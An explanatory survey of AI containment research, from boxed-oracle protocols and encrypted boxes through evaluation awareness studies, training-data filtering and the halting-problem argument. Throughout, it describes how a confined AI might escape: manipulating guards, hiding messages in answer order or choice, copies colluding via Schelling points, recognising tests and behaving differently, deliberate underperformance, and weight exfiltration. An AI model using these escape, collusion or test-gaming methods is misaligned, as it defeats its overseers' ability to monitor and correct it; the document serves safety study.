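Chalmers suggested that developers first create AIs inside a simulated world. An AI could do as it liked there without acting directly on our world. Developers could study its behavior in many environments before deciding whether to give it any access to the real world. Ideally the laws of the simulation would prevent any action inside from leading outside. In the film *The Matrix* a person leaves a simulated world by swallowing a red pill, and Chalmers wanted designers to provide no such exit. *The leakproof singularity* (2009),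 a blog report of an earlier talk, gives his advice as simulated worlds, no red pills, no external input, and slow progress.

He then explained why a perfect seal would be pointless. An AI is of no use or interest to people unless it affects them somehow, which requires them at least to observe it, and observing it lets information out. If researchers look into the simulation and see that its inhabitants have invented a better battery, they learn the design and somebody may build it, even though no inhabitant sent a message. An inhabitant who suspected it was being watched could stage such a demonstration on purpose.

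Chalmers thought an AI far above human level would almost certainly get out if it wanted to. It might not even have to talk to anyone if it knew enough about human psychology to guess what would make observers release it. For that reason, he also wanted to stop information about people from leaking in.

Chalmers still thought the ideal useful for early systems only somewhat more intelligent than people. Developers could expect to watch such systems for at least an initial period without handing over control. If they liked what they saw, they could lower the barriers in stages, beginning with limited communication. If they didn't, they could slow the simulation down and work on a different one. He ruled out switching off a simulation with conscious inhabitants, which he regarded as a form of genocide.

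### Yampolskiy's protocol

In his 2012 paper, Yampolskiy turned the ideal into a security problem. He defined the "AI confinement problem" as the challenge of keeping an AI in an environment from which it cannot exchange information with the outside, through legitimate or covert channels, without authorization from the people in charge of the confinement. Allowing authorized exchanges avoids Chalmers's difficulty. The designer then has to decide which information may leave.

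Yampolskiy surveyed the ways an AI might get around such a decision:

- It could work on the guards, with promises, threats or something more personal. For example, it might show a religious guard contradictions in his scripture until he doubted his purpose in life.
- It could exploit flaws in its hardware and software, or use a component in a way the designers never considered.
- It could make use of physics that people have not yet discovered.
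- People outside could break in and free it, whether they were thieves, sympathizers or disloyal staff.
- Information that leaked in could help it plan any of these.

Restricting its answers helps mainly against the manipulation of guards. Yampolskiy graded communication on a scale that starts with no restriction at all and tightens through free text, text of limited length, formal notation such as equations, and multiple choice, until it reaches silence. A parallel scale covers what the AI receives. Just short of silence he put what he called safe questions. A safe question meets these requirements:

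- People consider each possible answer equally likely beforehand.
- A person could find the answer without the AI's help.
- The answer fits into a single bit, such as yes or no.
- A group of experts has reviewed the question.

In his example, a scientist has two potential cures for cancer. She thinks they are equally likely to work, and each would take about three years to develop and test. If she tries the wrong one first, humanity still gets a cure, but three years later. She asks the AI which to try first.

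If exactly one of the cures works, guessing takes her three years half the time and six years the other half, or 4.5 years on average. An honest AI cuts that to three, saving a year and a half on average, although she could have found the answer herself. If the AI lies, she loses three years compared with the best case. Many people would die in those years, but nobody could put even that limit on the harm from a page of medical advice.

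The limit depends on the two options, which the AI did not choose. If both cures work but one causes a fatal illness twenty years later, the question still looks safe to the scientist, and a hostile AI will recommend the harmful cure. An expert panel can catch this only if its members know about the illness. Requiring that the answers look equally likely to people does not make their consequences equally good.

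Yampolskiy also wanted to use only unintelligent programs, with no power to release the AI, to supervise it and carry its messages. The AI couldn't persuade such programs, but it could exploit any bugs in them. He believed the communication protocol would be verifiably secure against leaks even if the AI had read a full description of it.

Yampolskiy made more modest claims about confinement as a whole. In his later essay, he calls long-term secure confinement unlikely and hopes that the protocol will give researchers "a little more time" to find a permanent solution. He nevertheless thought that people should never release the AI, even if they had good reason to believe it was benign. Chalmers praised the 2012 paper but doubted that rule, replying that somebody would probably build an unconfined AI eventually and that it would be better if the first one were benign.

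### One answer and twenty answers

We can measure how far safe questions protect people who ask many of them by comparing the AI with a coin toss. Suppose that without the AI they would settle each question by tossing a coin. Whatever the AI answers, the coin would have given the same answer half the time, so a single answer can at most double the probability of a bad outcome. If deciding by coin leads to disaster one time in 1,000, a hostile AI can raise that to at most one in 500 with a single answer.

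Each further answer doubles the maximum factor by which the AI can raise the probability of an accident, compared with random answers. Twenty yes-or-no answers can form 2^20 = 1,048,576 sequences, and the AI picks the sequence. It can therefore make an accident almost certain even if twenty coin tosses would cause it only once in a million times.

Chemists with a numbered list of 1,048,576 compounds could ask a contained AI whether the best drug is in the first half of the list, then whether it is in the first half of what remains, and so on. After twenty yes-or-no answers, they would have one compound, chosen by the AI. If one compound in 10,000 works well but causes damage that appears only years later, the list contains about 105 of these, and the AI could lead the chemists to any of them.

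The chemists could in principle have answered every question themselves by testing the whole list, but they never would have, which is why the twenty answers are so valuable to them. The series of questions therefore does more than save time, and the safety argument that relied on people being able to do without the AI is correspondingly weaker. A rule against chains of related questions would restore some protection but give up most of the benefit.

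Correct answers also lead people to trust the AI. The chance of getting twenty fair yes-or-no questions right by luck is less than one in a million, so the questioners will reasonably conclude that the AI knows what it is doing. They may then want to ask it why, or let it answer in a sentence. An AI could gain that trust without hiding a message in any of its answers. The coin calculation leaves out this effect, because it is valid only if people treat the AI's answers as they would treat the coin's.

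Free text can carry far more information. If the vocabulary is 50,000 words and every sequence of 300 words counts as a possible message, including nonsense, each word carries log2(50,000), or about 15.6 bits. That gives an upper bound of about 4,680 bits for a 300-word reply, and the number of possible replies has roughly 1,410 digits. Real English is more predictable. At one bit per character, a common rough estimate, the same reply of about 1,800 characters would carry 1,800 bits. At one safe question a day, with one bit per answer, the AI would still take almost five years to convey that much.

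Designers can limit an AI's capacity to hide messages in its answers without reducing what people learn. Suppose an AI has to name ten promising compounds, and the order doesn't matter. Ten items have 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders, so the AI can hide almost 22 bits in its choice of order, more than twenty yes-or-no answers can carry. If a separate program shuffles the list before anyone sees it, the order can no longer carry a message from the AI.

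Multiple-choice answers allow a similar trick, in which the sequence of letters spells out a message to an accomplice who sees only the letters. Assigning the letters at random for each question, and hiding the assignment from the AI until it has answered by content, prevents this. But shuffling works only on features that carry no intended meaning. The AI could still encode a message in its choice of the ten compounds, and also in their order if the chemists want them ranked from best to worst.

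### Taking away the choice of answer

An AI can often choose among many correct answers. For example, a theorem may have countless valid proofs, and the AI could pick one that contains a hidden message to the reader. In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010), Paul Christiano, who later became a prominent AI safety researcher, tried to remove this choice.

He imagined an AI that cares above all about getting a reward and avoiding a punishment. It submits a proof to an automatic filter, which checks the proof and reports to people only whether it is valid. The filter always reports after exactly ten minutes, so that the AI can't signal through timing. People first ask for a proof of length one, then of length two, and so on until an AI succeeds. Next they ask for a proof of that length beginning with 0 and, if there is none, one beginning with 1. They rebuild the proof bit by bit in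 this way, using a fresh AI for each question.

An AI can't fake success, because the filter checks its work, and it is punished if it hides a proof it could have found. If the incentives hold, people get the shortest proof the AIs could find, or the alphabetically first if several are equally short, so no AI can choose a proof to suit itself. The basic method needs about two questions per bit. Christiano also sketched a faster one that would extract a proof a trillion characters long in about 80 questions. It uses repeated halving first to find the proof's length, and then to find enough random extra conditions that only one proof can satisfy them all. The last AI can then safely hand over the whole proof.

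Commenters found a flaw in the incentives. Separate AIs might predict one another's reasoning and cooperate without contact. All of them could claim to have no short proof, accept the punishment, and wait until proofs were allowed to be long enough to contain a harmful message. An AI might make that sacrifice if it expected an escaped successor to reward it later. Christiano at first defended the scheme for AIs that care only about the first button pressed, but later added a note to the post saying "This scheme doesn't work at all." His filter limited each AI to one bit, but he had no way to prove how a group of such AIs would behave.

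### An encrypted box

A one-bit filter also doesn't stop the computer from giving off heat and radio waves, which a program may be able to vary to send signals. In a companion post, *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2010), Christiano tried to close these covert channels with fully homomorphic encryption. *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data* (Gentry, 2010) describes this as a way to delegate the processing of data without giving away access to it. A worker without the decryption key can compute any function of the data, and the result stays encrypted.

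A simple scheme shows how this is possible for addition. To hide the numbers 40 and 55, their owner adds a secret number to each, 310 to the first and 127 to the second, and gives the worker 350 and 182. The worker adds these and returns 532. The owner subtracts the total of the secret numbers, 437, and gets 95, the sum of 40 and 55. The worker has done the addition without learning either number. A fully homomorphic scheme also supports multiplication, and those two operations are enough to build any program.

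In Christiano's box the encrypted data include the AI:

1. Operators encrypt the AI's program and all the information it will need, and keep the secret key away from the machine.
2. The machine runs the encrypted program. It handles only scrambled numbers, and nobody watching it can tell what they represent.
3. A checking program, also running under encryption, tests the AI's output. The operators decrypt one bit, which tells them whether the output passed.
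4. Only if it passed do they go any further. In Christiano's main example the output is a second AI with provably good intentions. The operators run that one under encryption too, and decrypt only what it has to say.

Christiano's protection is unusually strong because it doesn't require a list of every channel through which information could leak, which Lampson doubted anyone could compile. Suppose the boxed AI could vary the machine's heat enough for someone outside to detect. That person could then use a thermometer to tell an encrypted AI from an encrypted harmless program. But good encryption makes any two encrypted messages practically indistinguishable to anyone without the key, so a detectable signal would mean that the AI had broken the encryption. The guarantee therefore depends on the difficulty of certain mathematical problems.

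The box also depends on keeping the key secret. Computers that use the key can leak traces of it, for instance as radiation, and Christiano conceded that a powerful enough AI might recover them. The box also doesn't protect people once they decrypt an answer. The AI can influence them by choosing among possible answers, including harmful ones, unless the problem has only one correct solution and a program can check it.

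In the comments, Yudkowsky objected to the main example. He thought people were very unlikely to learn how to verify the good intentions of an AI designed by a hostile superintelligence before they learned to build a good AI themselves. Christiano agreed that the test was the weak point but defended the quarantine. His view seems right, and it means the box is most useful for mathematics and similar work, where checking an answer is much easier than finding it.

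Yampolskiy's protocol used the same cryptography more narrowly. It would give the AI important modules of its own program only in encrypted form, so that the AI could run them but not study them. If the encryption works, there is little reason besides the extra computation to encrypt only a few modules.

*FHE can't save us* (2024), a post on LessWrong, puts the overhead of fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) for large neural networks at between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times ordinary computing. A reply that normally takes ten seconds would take between about three hours and 116 days, and ninety days of training would take at least 246 years. An earlier version of the post, *The pragmatic side of cryptographically boxing AI*, explains that specialized chips don't solve the problem because encrypted computing requires vastly more operations, however efficiently a chip performs each one.

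These are one writer's estimates, and the range is too wide to be of much use for any particular system. Christiano thought large speedups were possible in principle, since he had borrowed a tool made for a different purpose. But even at the lower figure, no company could run a popular chatbot this way, and an agent that browses the web would have to decrypt its requests before sending them.

Some people have kept working on the idea regardless. *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy* (2023) describes a programmer's several months of studying mathematics to build such a box. In the discussion, the programmer thought that 256 decrypted bits would be too many if people examined them closely, and would not approve of building a superintelligence even if the plan was to decrypt nothing.

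### When several agents share a few bits

Christiano's question scheme failed because separate AIs might act together, and the box would not prevent that once people began decrypting answers. Schroeder de Witt raised the same difficulty in June 2026 when he pointed out that a cap on leaked bits does not cap the harm agents can do together. In the problem he calls strategic confinement, the program inside and the party outside are both learned agents that can reason about each other.

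He begins with a case where the customer can't use Lampson's preferred remedy, calculating the bill herself, because the pricing program is too complicated or too secret for her to run. She can tell that the bill is roughly plausible but can't check the last digits, so she can only limit the size of the leak.

Two agents that learned from much the same data can use the channel's capacity very efficiently. In game theory, a Schelling point is a choice that people converge on without discussion because it stands out. For example, strangers who have to meet in New York but can't communicate may all go to Grand Central station. Similarly, both agents may find it obvious which fact about a customer matters most. They can then use all of the capacity for the answer, because they don't have to agree first on what the message is about.

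To prevent this by limiting capacity alone, the customer would have to set the limit below the information content of that one fact. Suppose the fact is whether a borrower will default, and 2% of borrowers do. Because the answer is usually no, it contains only about 0.14 bits on average. A cap of one bit per borrower is therefore about seven times the capacity the agents need. To withhold even part of the answer, the cap would have to be less than one bit for every seven borrowers.

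Schroeder de Witt accepts that this is compression, which information theory already allows for, but argues that the agents choose what to keep according to how much harm it does. A cap protects much better when the harm is spread thinly over a long record, and he thinks the older reasoning often works unchanged in that case.

He also doesn't expect better monitoring to restore the balance as agents improve. An overseer can test for a secret channel by posing as one of the agents, but this stops working if the agents can verify each other's identity. Planning, coding and modeling other minds all make secret signaling easier, and developers want those abilities for ordinary work. He suggests changing the agents' incentives or what they know in common, though he admits that nobody has a clear way to do the second.

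The safety of safe questions depends largely on who reads the answers. A scientist choosing between two cures shares no private convention with the AI, so a "yes" tells her only the answer to her question. If she passes that answer to another copy of the same model for analysis, the copy may find more meaning in it. When several copies each answer one safe question for a different team, their answers can also combine into a result that none of the review panels has seen. Even if each copy gives only one bit, ten copies can produce 1,024 different combinations of answers.

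### From answers to weights

Developers did not adopt the narrow answer for their main products, for reasons already visible in the literature. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that burying an AI's computers in concrete would easily stop it from affecting the world, but that people build AI because they want it to affect the world. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), which Yampolskiy coauthored, judged both his earlier measures and Christiano's too burdensome for competitive projects.

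Current practice is far from Yampolskiy's limit of one bit per reply. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5, released in August 2025, gives a maximum reply length of 128,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens, a reply can carry at most about 2.25 million bits. Developers do limit length, but for reasons of cost and computing capacity. One-bit answers are still used for narrow tasks, such as reporting only whether a message breaks a rule.

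Bandwidth limits are still used, but now to protect the model's weights. Anthropic's security controls of May 2025 included preliminary egress bandwidth controls, which restrict how fast data can flow out of the secure computing environments that hold the weights. Anthropic reasoned that because the weights are such large files, the limit gives security staff time to notice and block a transfer. Such a limit works whether a person or the model itself is trying to steal the weights.

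A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A thief might compress the weights to half a byte each and accept somewhat worse performance, so a cautious defender should plan for the smaller file.

| Cap on outgoing data | Time for 2 terabytes | Time for 0.5 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 4.6 days |
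| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 46 days |
| 100 kilobits per second | 5.1 years | 1.3 years |

The company's cap on outgoing data must leave room for replies to customers. If a data center sends out a million tokens a second at four bytes each, it needs 32 megabits per second for legitimate traffic. At that speed, the full 2 terabytes of weights could be sent out in under six days. But a thief would have to hide the weights among the replies. If the monitors catch anything that adds more than 1% to normal traffic, the theft would take about 579 days, or 145 for the compressed file.

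A bandwidth limit is much better suited to preventing the theft of a model's weights than to restricting an AI's answers. Most of a stolen model's value depends on having nearly the whole file, so the harm is spread over trillions of bits, and Schroeder de Witt finds that a cap still protects in that situation. The limit does not stop an employee from walking out with a portable drive. If an encrypted copy of the weights is already on a computer elsewhere, the thief needs only the key, and a 256-bit key can leave in about a quarter of a second at one kilobit per second. Anthropic did not give a figure for its cap in its announcement, so outsiders cannot calculate how long a theft from its systems would take.

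## Limiting what a contained AI can know

A cap on outgoing data does not limit incoming information, and an AI that understands its guards and hardware can make better use of the few bits it can send. Chalmers and Yampolskiy both worried about information leaking into the box. Babcock and colleagues went further and asked which information developers should keep out.

### What to withhold

Their list starts with material that would directly help an AI plan an escape:

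- personal information about the researchers;
- books on psychology, negotiation or salesmanship;
- books on computer security;
- manuals for the software and hardware that the AI runs on.

A somewhat more sophisticated AI could use indirect sources, learning psychology from novels and working out facts about its own machine from physics and engineering texts. The easiest precaution is to withhold such material. A content filter could help by catching sensitive passages in a larger dataset, though the researcher would still have to decide what to share. Babcock and colleagues also suggest preventing the AI from accumulating information about its researchers between runs.

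Security engineers usually distrust this kind of secrecy. They dismissively call a defense "security through obscurity" if it works only as long as attackers don't know how it works. A company that sells door locks can't keep the mechanism secret, because anyone can buy a lock and take it apart. Babcock and colleagues reply that researchers control all the information a contained AI learns from, so hiding something from it is more feasible than hiding how a product works from the people who buy it.

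That covers only what people tell the AI, not what it works out for itself. The same authors concede that an AI able to perform experiments might use them to figure out its environment, as humanity did. Nobody knew how much evidence it would need. They cite Yudkowsky's speculation that a superintelligent mind could learn much about how the world works from very little data. They also cite Dileep George, a co-founder of the AI company Vicarious, who argued that learning takes a great deal of gradual observation.

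Keeping an AI ignorant also hinders value learning. A system meant to look after people has to learn that parents will give up almost anything for a sick child, but it could use that knowledge to decide what to promise a guard whose daughter is ill. Babcock and colleagues hoped that some subset of information about human preferences might be enough to teach values but not enough to manipulate anyone. They did not count on it, and expected that developers would need stronger barriers of other kinds to compensate for the information an AI gains through value learning.

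### A world built for the AI

A stronger version of the idea replaces the AI's entire surroundings with a simulation. Chalmers had proposed simulated worlds mainly to keep an AI's actions inside them. Babcock and colleagues also wanted the simulation to give the AI as few clues as possible about the world outside. They thought DeepMind's Atari-playing program arguably worked this way already, since it received only the game and responded only with moves.

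But the Atari program itself ran on an ordinary computer outside the game, and a cleverer program might look for bugs in that computer. The strictest version would therefore put the AI's computations inside the virtual world too, with a theoretical guarantee that even a full description of that world reveals nothing significant about ours. Babcock and colleagues doubted that anyone could get such a guarantee.

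Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom had already raised several difficulties with virtual worlds in their 2012 paper. If the world is crude, with stones that have no grain under a magnifying glass and roads that all stop after a mile, an intelligent inhabitant will conclude that somebody built it and start to wonder why.

A detailed simulated world is more convincing, but building one requires including the knowledge it is meant to hide. The AI learns real chemistry from realistic simulated chemistry, and human psychology from simulated neighbors that bargain, flatter and lose their tempers as people do. Designers could invent a different physics and alien neighbors, but then the AI would be little use for questions about our world, and its treatment of aliens would be weak evidence of how it would treat us.

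Some people hope that an AI will behave well simply because it suspects it is in a simulation. Suppose it is 99% sure of this and expects its makers to switch it off if it misbehaves. Count being switched off as a loss of 1 unit, and let G be what it would gain by escaping in the real world. An attempt is worthwhile only if 0.01 × G is greater than 0.99 × 1, so G has to be more than 99 units, and an AI with modest aims would not try to escape.

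Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom objected that a system may still care about a world it believes to be simulated. An AI that wants to fill its surroundings with paperclips may want that just as much when it thinks the surroundings are software. The deterrent then depends entirely on the AI wanting to avoid being shut down, and if it acts in the mistaken belief that its world is simulated, it does real damage.

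The AI also has to remain unsure whether it is in a simulation. If it starts with odds of 99 to 1 in favor of a simulation, then notices something a thousand times as common in real use as in simulations, the odds become about 10 to 1 against.

### What a language model has already read

In 2017 researchers could still imagine personally selecting the material an AI would learn from. Language models now learn from much of the public web, which is far more text than anyone can inspect. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained fairly small models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. At three-quarters of a word per token, a person reading 250 words a minute without sleeping would need over 3,000 years to read that much. Developers still decide what a model learns from, but they do it by writing rules that programs apply to documents nobody has read.

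A model's training data includes everything on the 2017 list unless a rule removes it. The same is true of the containment literature, including the papers on oracles, the accounts of AI-box games and the forum arguments about how to fool an AI with a simulated world. If the model has a search tool, it can look up whatever its training data left out.

Laboratories can still keep some things secret, such as which checks they are running this week. But the public web contains many tests for AI systems and much discussion of them, so a model can learn what a test looks like, which is what testers most need it not to know.

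### Models that recognize a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, whether or not it says so. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, published experiments on training models not to misbehave covertly, such as by secretly breaking a rule. The training reduced covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4%. In one training run, however, the share of samples in which the model's written reasoning showed awareness of a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The researchers also found that this awareness made covert behavior less common. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from models getting better at spotting tests.

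Counting how often models mention being tested gives only a minimum for how often they notice, because a model can notice a test without mentioning it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) instead measured whether models can tell tests from real use when asked. The researchers, from LASR Labs and the UK AI Security Institute, assembled 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real conversations and coding sessions. After each transcript, they asked the model questions such as whether the user wanted to accomplish a practical task or measure the model's performance. Because models respond differently to the wording, the researchers used, for each model, the set of up to five questions from a pool of 20 that best brought out its ability.

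The researchers scored 12 models on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.89, which means that, given one random test transcript and one random non-test transcript, it would rate the test as more test-like about 89% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored lowest, at 0.76. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest model in the study scored higher than its older ones.

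These scores measure what a model can tell when prompted, but without a prompt the question may never come up during a real test. Li and colleagues therefore treat the scores as an upper bound. They also admit that this assumes honest answers, which neither they nor earlier researchers have checked. A model could hide its ability by deliberately answering wrongly.

Developers now discuss the problem in their system cards, the documents that describe a new model's tests and risks. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that stated awareness rose from 20% to 80% during training. In May 2026 Anthropic mentioned "concerning hints related to evaluation awareness" in Claude Opus 4.8. In June it called the rates in Claude Mythos 5 significant and said that the model does not always state its awareness. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported significantly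 more stated awareness than in earlier models.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September with the company's most capable release so far, distinguishes "metagaming" from "oversight gaming". In metagaming, a model reasons about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. In oversight gaming, it also acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the test result was supposed to mean. Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of its Astra samples at high reasoning effort, according to the news site Forkast. These percentages can't be used to show a trend, because they come from different tests and counting methods.

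As with an oracle's sampled answers, 1,000 passes in a row would normally put a limit of about 0.3% on a model's failure rate. But if the model recognized 900 of the tests and would have behaved well in those regardless, only the other 100 show how it behaves when it thinks nobody is checking, and 100 passes support a limit of only about 3%. If it recognized all 1,000, the results support no limit. Testers can't discard the tests the model recognized, because they don't know which ones they were.

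The error can go either way, because a model may behave well if it thinks people are watching, or badly if it thinks nothing in a simulation has real consequences. It may also deliberately underperform on tests of ability. OpenAI reports that in a simulation built from more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehavior as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Either better conduct or better recognition of simulations could explain that result. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI revised it to say that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

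Testers have tried to keep models from knowing that they are being tested. One method takes a real conversation, deletes the last reply and has the model under test write a new one, so that nearly everything the model sees is genuine. Li and colleagues found that the conversation still contains traces of the model that wrote the original replies. Going back as many as nine messages did not remove them.

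Other researchers find the pattern of activity inside the network that appears when a model recognizes a test, and suppress it. Li and colleagues cite several groups who found that this changes how safely a model behaves. This approach seems the most promising because it doesn't require a perfect imitation of the world. But it requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers of commercial models usually lack. The change in behavior also means that the unaltered model's good results may have depended on it recognizing the test.

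### Filtering the training data

Developers can still keep a model ignorant of a particular subject by removing material about it from the training data. O'Brien and colleagues tried this with biology that could contribute to a weapon. They used a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge so they could publish their models.

The filter works in two steps:

1. A program searches each document for terms from a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 papers on the subject. Documents with fewer than two of these terms go straight into the training data. About 92% of the main dataset passed this way.
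2. A small neural network reads the rest and decides which are really about the unwanted subject. This keeps, for instance, an ordinary medical article that mentions pathogens.

The strongest version of the filter skips the second step and removes everything the blocklist catches. Even with both steps, filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train a model.

The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion weights on filtered and unfiltered data. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered ones on general knowledge. They scored close to chance on the withheld biology when they judged each possible answer separately, and somewhat better when they were given all the options together.

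O'Brien and colleagues next tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on chosen material. For comparison, they used circuit breaking, which leaves the training data unchanged but, after training, scrambles how the network processes an unwanted topic.

| Attack | Filtered data | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the withheld biology | Largely held for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens | Gave way much sooner |
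| Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia text | Held | Quickly failed |
| Putting the answer in the prompt | Failed | Held |
| Fine-tuning plus the answer in the prompt | Failed | Failed |

Filtering withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, more than ten times as many as the best existing methods, but that is still not much. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, and someone able to run 100 steps can generally run thousands. O'Brien and colleagues think good data would be harder to get, since the stand-in dataset and its test questions cost over $200,000 to make. They also caution that their models were small and far from state of the art, and that a different attack might do better.

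The third row of the table matters most for containment. The researchers gave the filtered models 1,000 biology questions, each with a scientific abstract containing the answer, and the models did well. A filtered model lacks the facts but can still read and reason about them when they are supplied. Filtering therefore keeps the knowledge from the model only if somebody also controls its prompts, its search tool and any notes it keeps. O'Brien and colleagues point out that providers of closed models can make use of this by letting only trusted users connect the model to a database of the missing knowledge.

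If somebody steals the weights, the model still lacks the withheld knowledge, and a thief who wants it to have that knowledge has to add it.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to teach the models falsehoods by having a language model rewrite the biology papers with errors and mixing the results into the training data. This worked no better than filtering alone, and often raised the models' scores on the real biology. They suspect that the false documents, produced one at a time, were not consistent enough to create a coherent false belief, and that the biological vocabulary helped the models guess. Anyone building a deceptive virtual world would face the same problem of consistency on a far larger scale.

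In the same month, August 2025, Anthropic reported its own experiments with filtering out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on a four-option multiple-choice test, where guessing scores 25%, fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. The filtering removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing, with no significant loss on harmless subjects.

A similar filter could in principle remove the containment literature or the security manuals on the 2017 list, though it would probably work better on some of this material than on the rest. O'Brien and colleagues contrast their success with other groups' attempts to filter out toxic text, which sometimes left models easier to prompt into bad behavior. They hypothesize that precise facts come from a small number of documents, whereas a tendency such as rudeness needs no precise facts and can emerge anyway. If they are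 right, a filter might hide how a particular monitoring program works but wouldn't stop a model from developing a tendency to avoid monitoring. Computer security is also awkward to filter out because it overlaps heavily with the programming skills that customers pay for.

Even so, at least one developer seems to have avoided some training in that area. The blogger thezvi writes in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic's model of July 2026 is weaker at cyberattacks and biological threats than its general ability would suggest, partly because the company avoided relevant training. That is a commentator's reading, and skipping some training is not the same as filtering the web. OpenAI credits part of Astra's better alignment to changes in its pre-training data, but says little about them in its overview. O'Brien and colleagues surveyed such statements in 2025 and found that several leading developers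 mentioned filtering harmful content, but none gave precise details of what they had removed or how well it worked.

Developers have stopped trying to keep an AI ignorant of people and of its own situation, but they are again withholding information about a few dangerous subjects. The public evidence for this return comes mainly from small research models. The 2025 filters are meant mostly to stop an AI from teaching its users to make weapons, whereas the 2017 list was meant to stop it from outwitting its keepers.

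## How strong containment has to be

Short answers and withheld information make an escape harder but not impossible. People often cite a 2021 proof as evidence that nothing can rule it out.

### The proof from the halting problem

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, argue that total containment is impossible in principle because there are limits to what any computer can calculate. They start from the halting problem, which is the problem of determining whether a program, started on a given input, will ever finish. This is easy for many programs, but Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no single procedure can do it correctly for every program and every input. Running the program and waiting isn't enough, because a program that is still going after a year might finish the next day.

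A perfect container, in the paper's terms, needs a procedure called Harm. It takes a program and its input, which for an AI includes the state of the world, and decides whether running the program would harm people. It must always reach a decision and always be right. A second procedure, Control, then blocks the program if the answer is yes and lets it run if the answer is no. The proof shows that nobody can write Harm:

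1. Suppose that somebody has written it.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I, sealed off from the world, and then does something that harms people and takes a finite time.
3. If T finishes, HaltHarm goes on to do the harm. If T runs forever, HaltHarm never gets that far.
4. Harm must therefore answer "yes" for HaltHarm if T finishes on I, and "no" if it doesn't.
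5. This works for every T and every I, so Harm would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that no procedure can, so Harm cannot exist.

For example, T could go through the even numbers from 4 upward and stop if it finds one that is not the sum of two prime numbers. Mathematicians have wondered since 1742 whether such a number exists. If a command that deletes a hospital's records were added at the end of the program, a perfect checker would have to settle that question to decide whether the program is harmful.

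To apply the result to AI, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program a computer can run, and that it has at least one way to harm people. Control depends on Harm, so under these assumptions perfect control is also impossible.

The Max Planck Society gave the public a strong version of the claim in its press release *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, where the paper's coauthor Iyad Rahwan calls the containment algorithm "unusable". Sawsan Haider argues from the halting problem and Gödel's incompleteness theorem that complete control of an advanced AI is unattainable. Her definition of complete control is demanding, since it requires people to be able to predict everything the AI will do.

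### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem rules out a checker that works for all programs, but a developer has one particular system to check. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge research center that studies existential risk, makes this objection by comparing the problem to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement but people can still prove Pythagoras's theorem. Similarly, anyone can see what a program will do if it only prints "I am not dangerous" and stops. Even Yampolskiy, who is very pessimistic about containment, remarks in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that the proof succeeds "only for arbitrary programs". *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) studies when proofs about an arbitrary machine's behavior would be logically possible.

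The busy beaver, an example Alfonseca and colleagues use themselves, illustrates the difference. It is a very simple machine that writes the most symbols possible for its number of internal states on a blank tape and then stops. No procedure can recognize busy beavers of every size. When the paper came out, nobody knew whether the best five-state machine found so far, which stops after 47,176,870 steps, was a busy beaver. In 2024 an online collaboration proved that it was, though even the six-state case looks hopeless. Alfonseca and colleagues reasonably infer that inspecting a superintelligence would be much harder still, but the theorem does not measure difficulty.

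Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program, which is meant to close this gap. CSER replies that engineers could in principle build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. Present agents are far from that, since much of their work involves writing and running new programs. Alfonseca and colleagues add that the methods for proving software correct work only for restricted kinds of program, such as train scheduling, and that a system meant to deal with epidemics or climate change could not be so restricted. CSER concedes that complex AI systems may be unpredictable in practice even if they are predictable in principle.

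A container can also prevent harm without anyone having to predict it. If the number-checking program runs on a computer with no connection to the hospital, the command to delete the records will fail, even if nobody knows whether the program would ever reach that command.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, take a similar approach with a filter on an AI's outputs. A second program, the judge, examines each output the model produces. If the judge rejects it, the filter sends out a harmless substitute. This requires much less checking than testing the model in advance. An input of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of plain text, can take roughly 10^301 different values, and no computer could test them all. The filter has to examine only the output the model produces.

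The filter works only if the model finishes. A single pass through an ordinary neural network always finishes, because it consists of a fixed number of calculations. A language model repeats that pass for each piece of text it produces and might in theory never end its reply, so developers cut it off after a set length. An agent runs the model inside a further loop, which again might never end. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the whole agent into a final state after a certain number of steps.

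Melo and colleagues acknowledge that writing the judge is the hard part. If the model's output is itself a program, the judge has to decide whether that program is harmful, which is the problem the theorem began with. The judge can reject such outputs or pass them only to another restricted computer.

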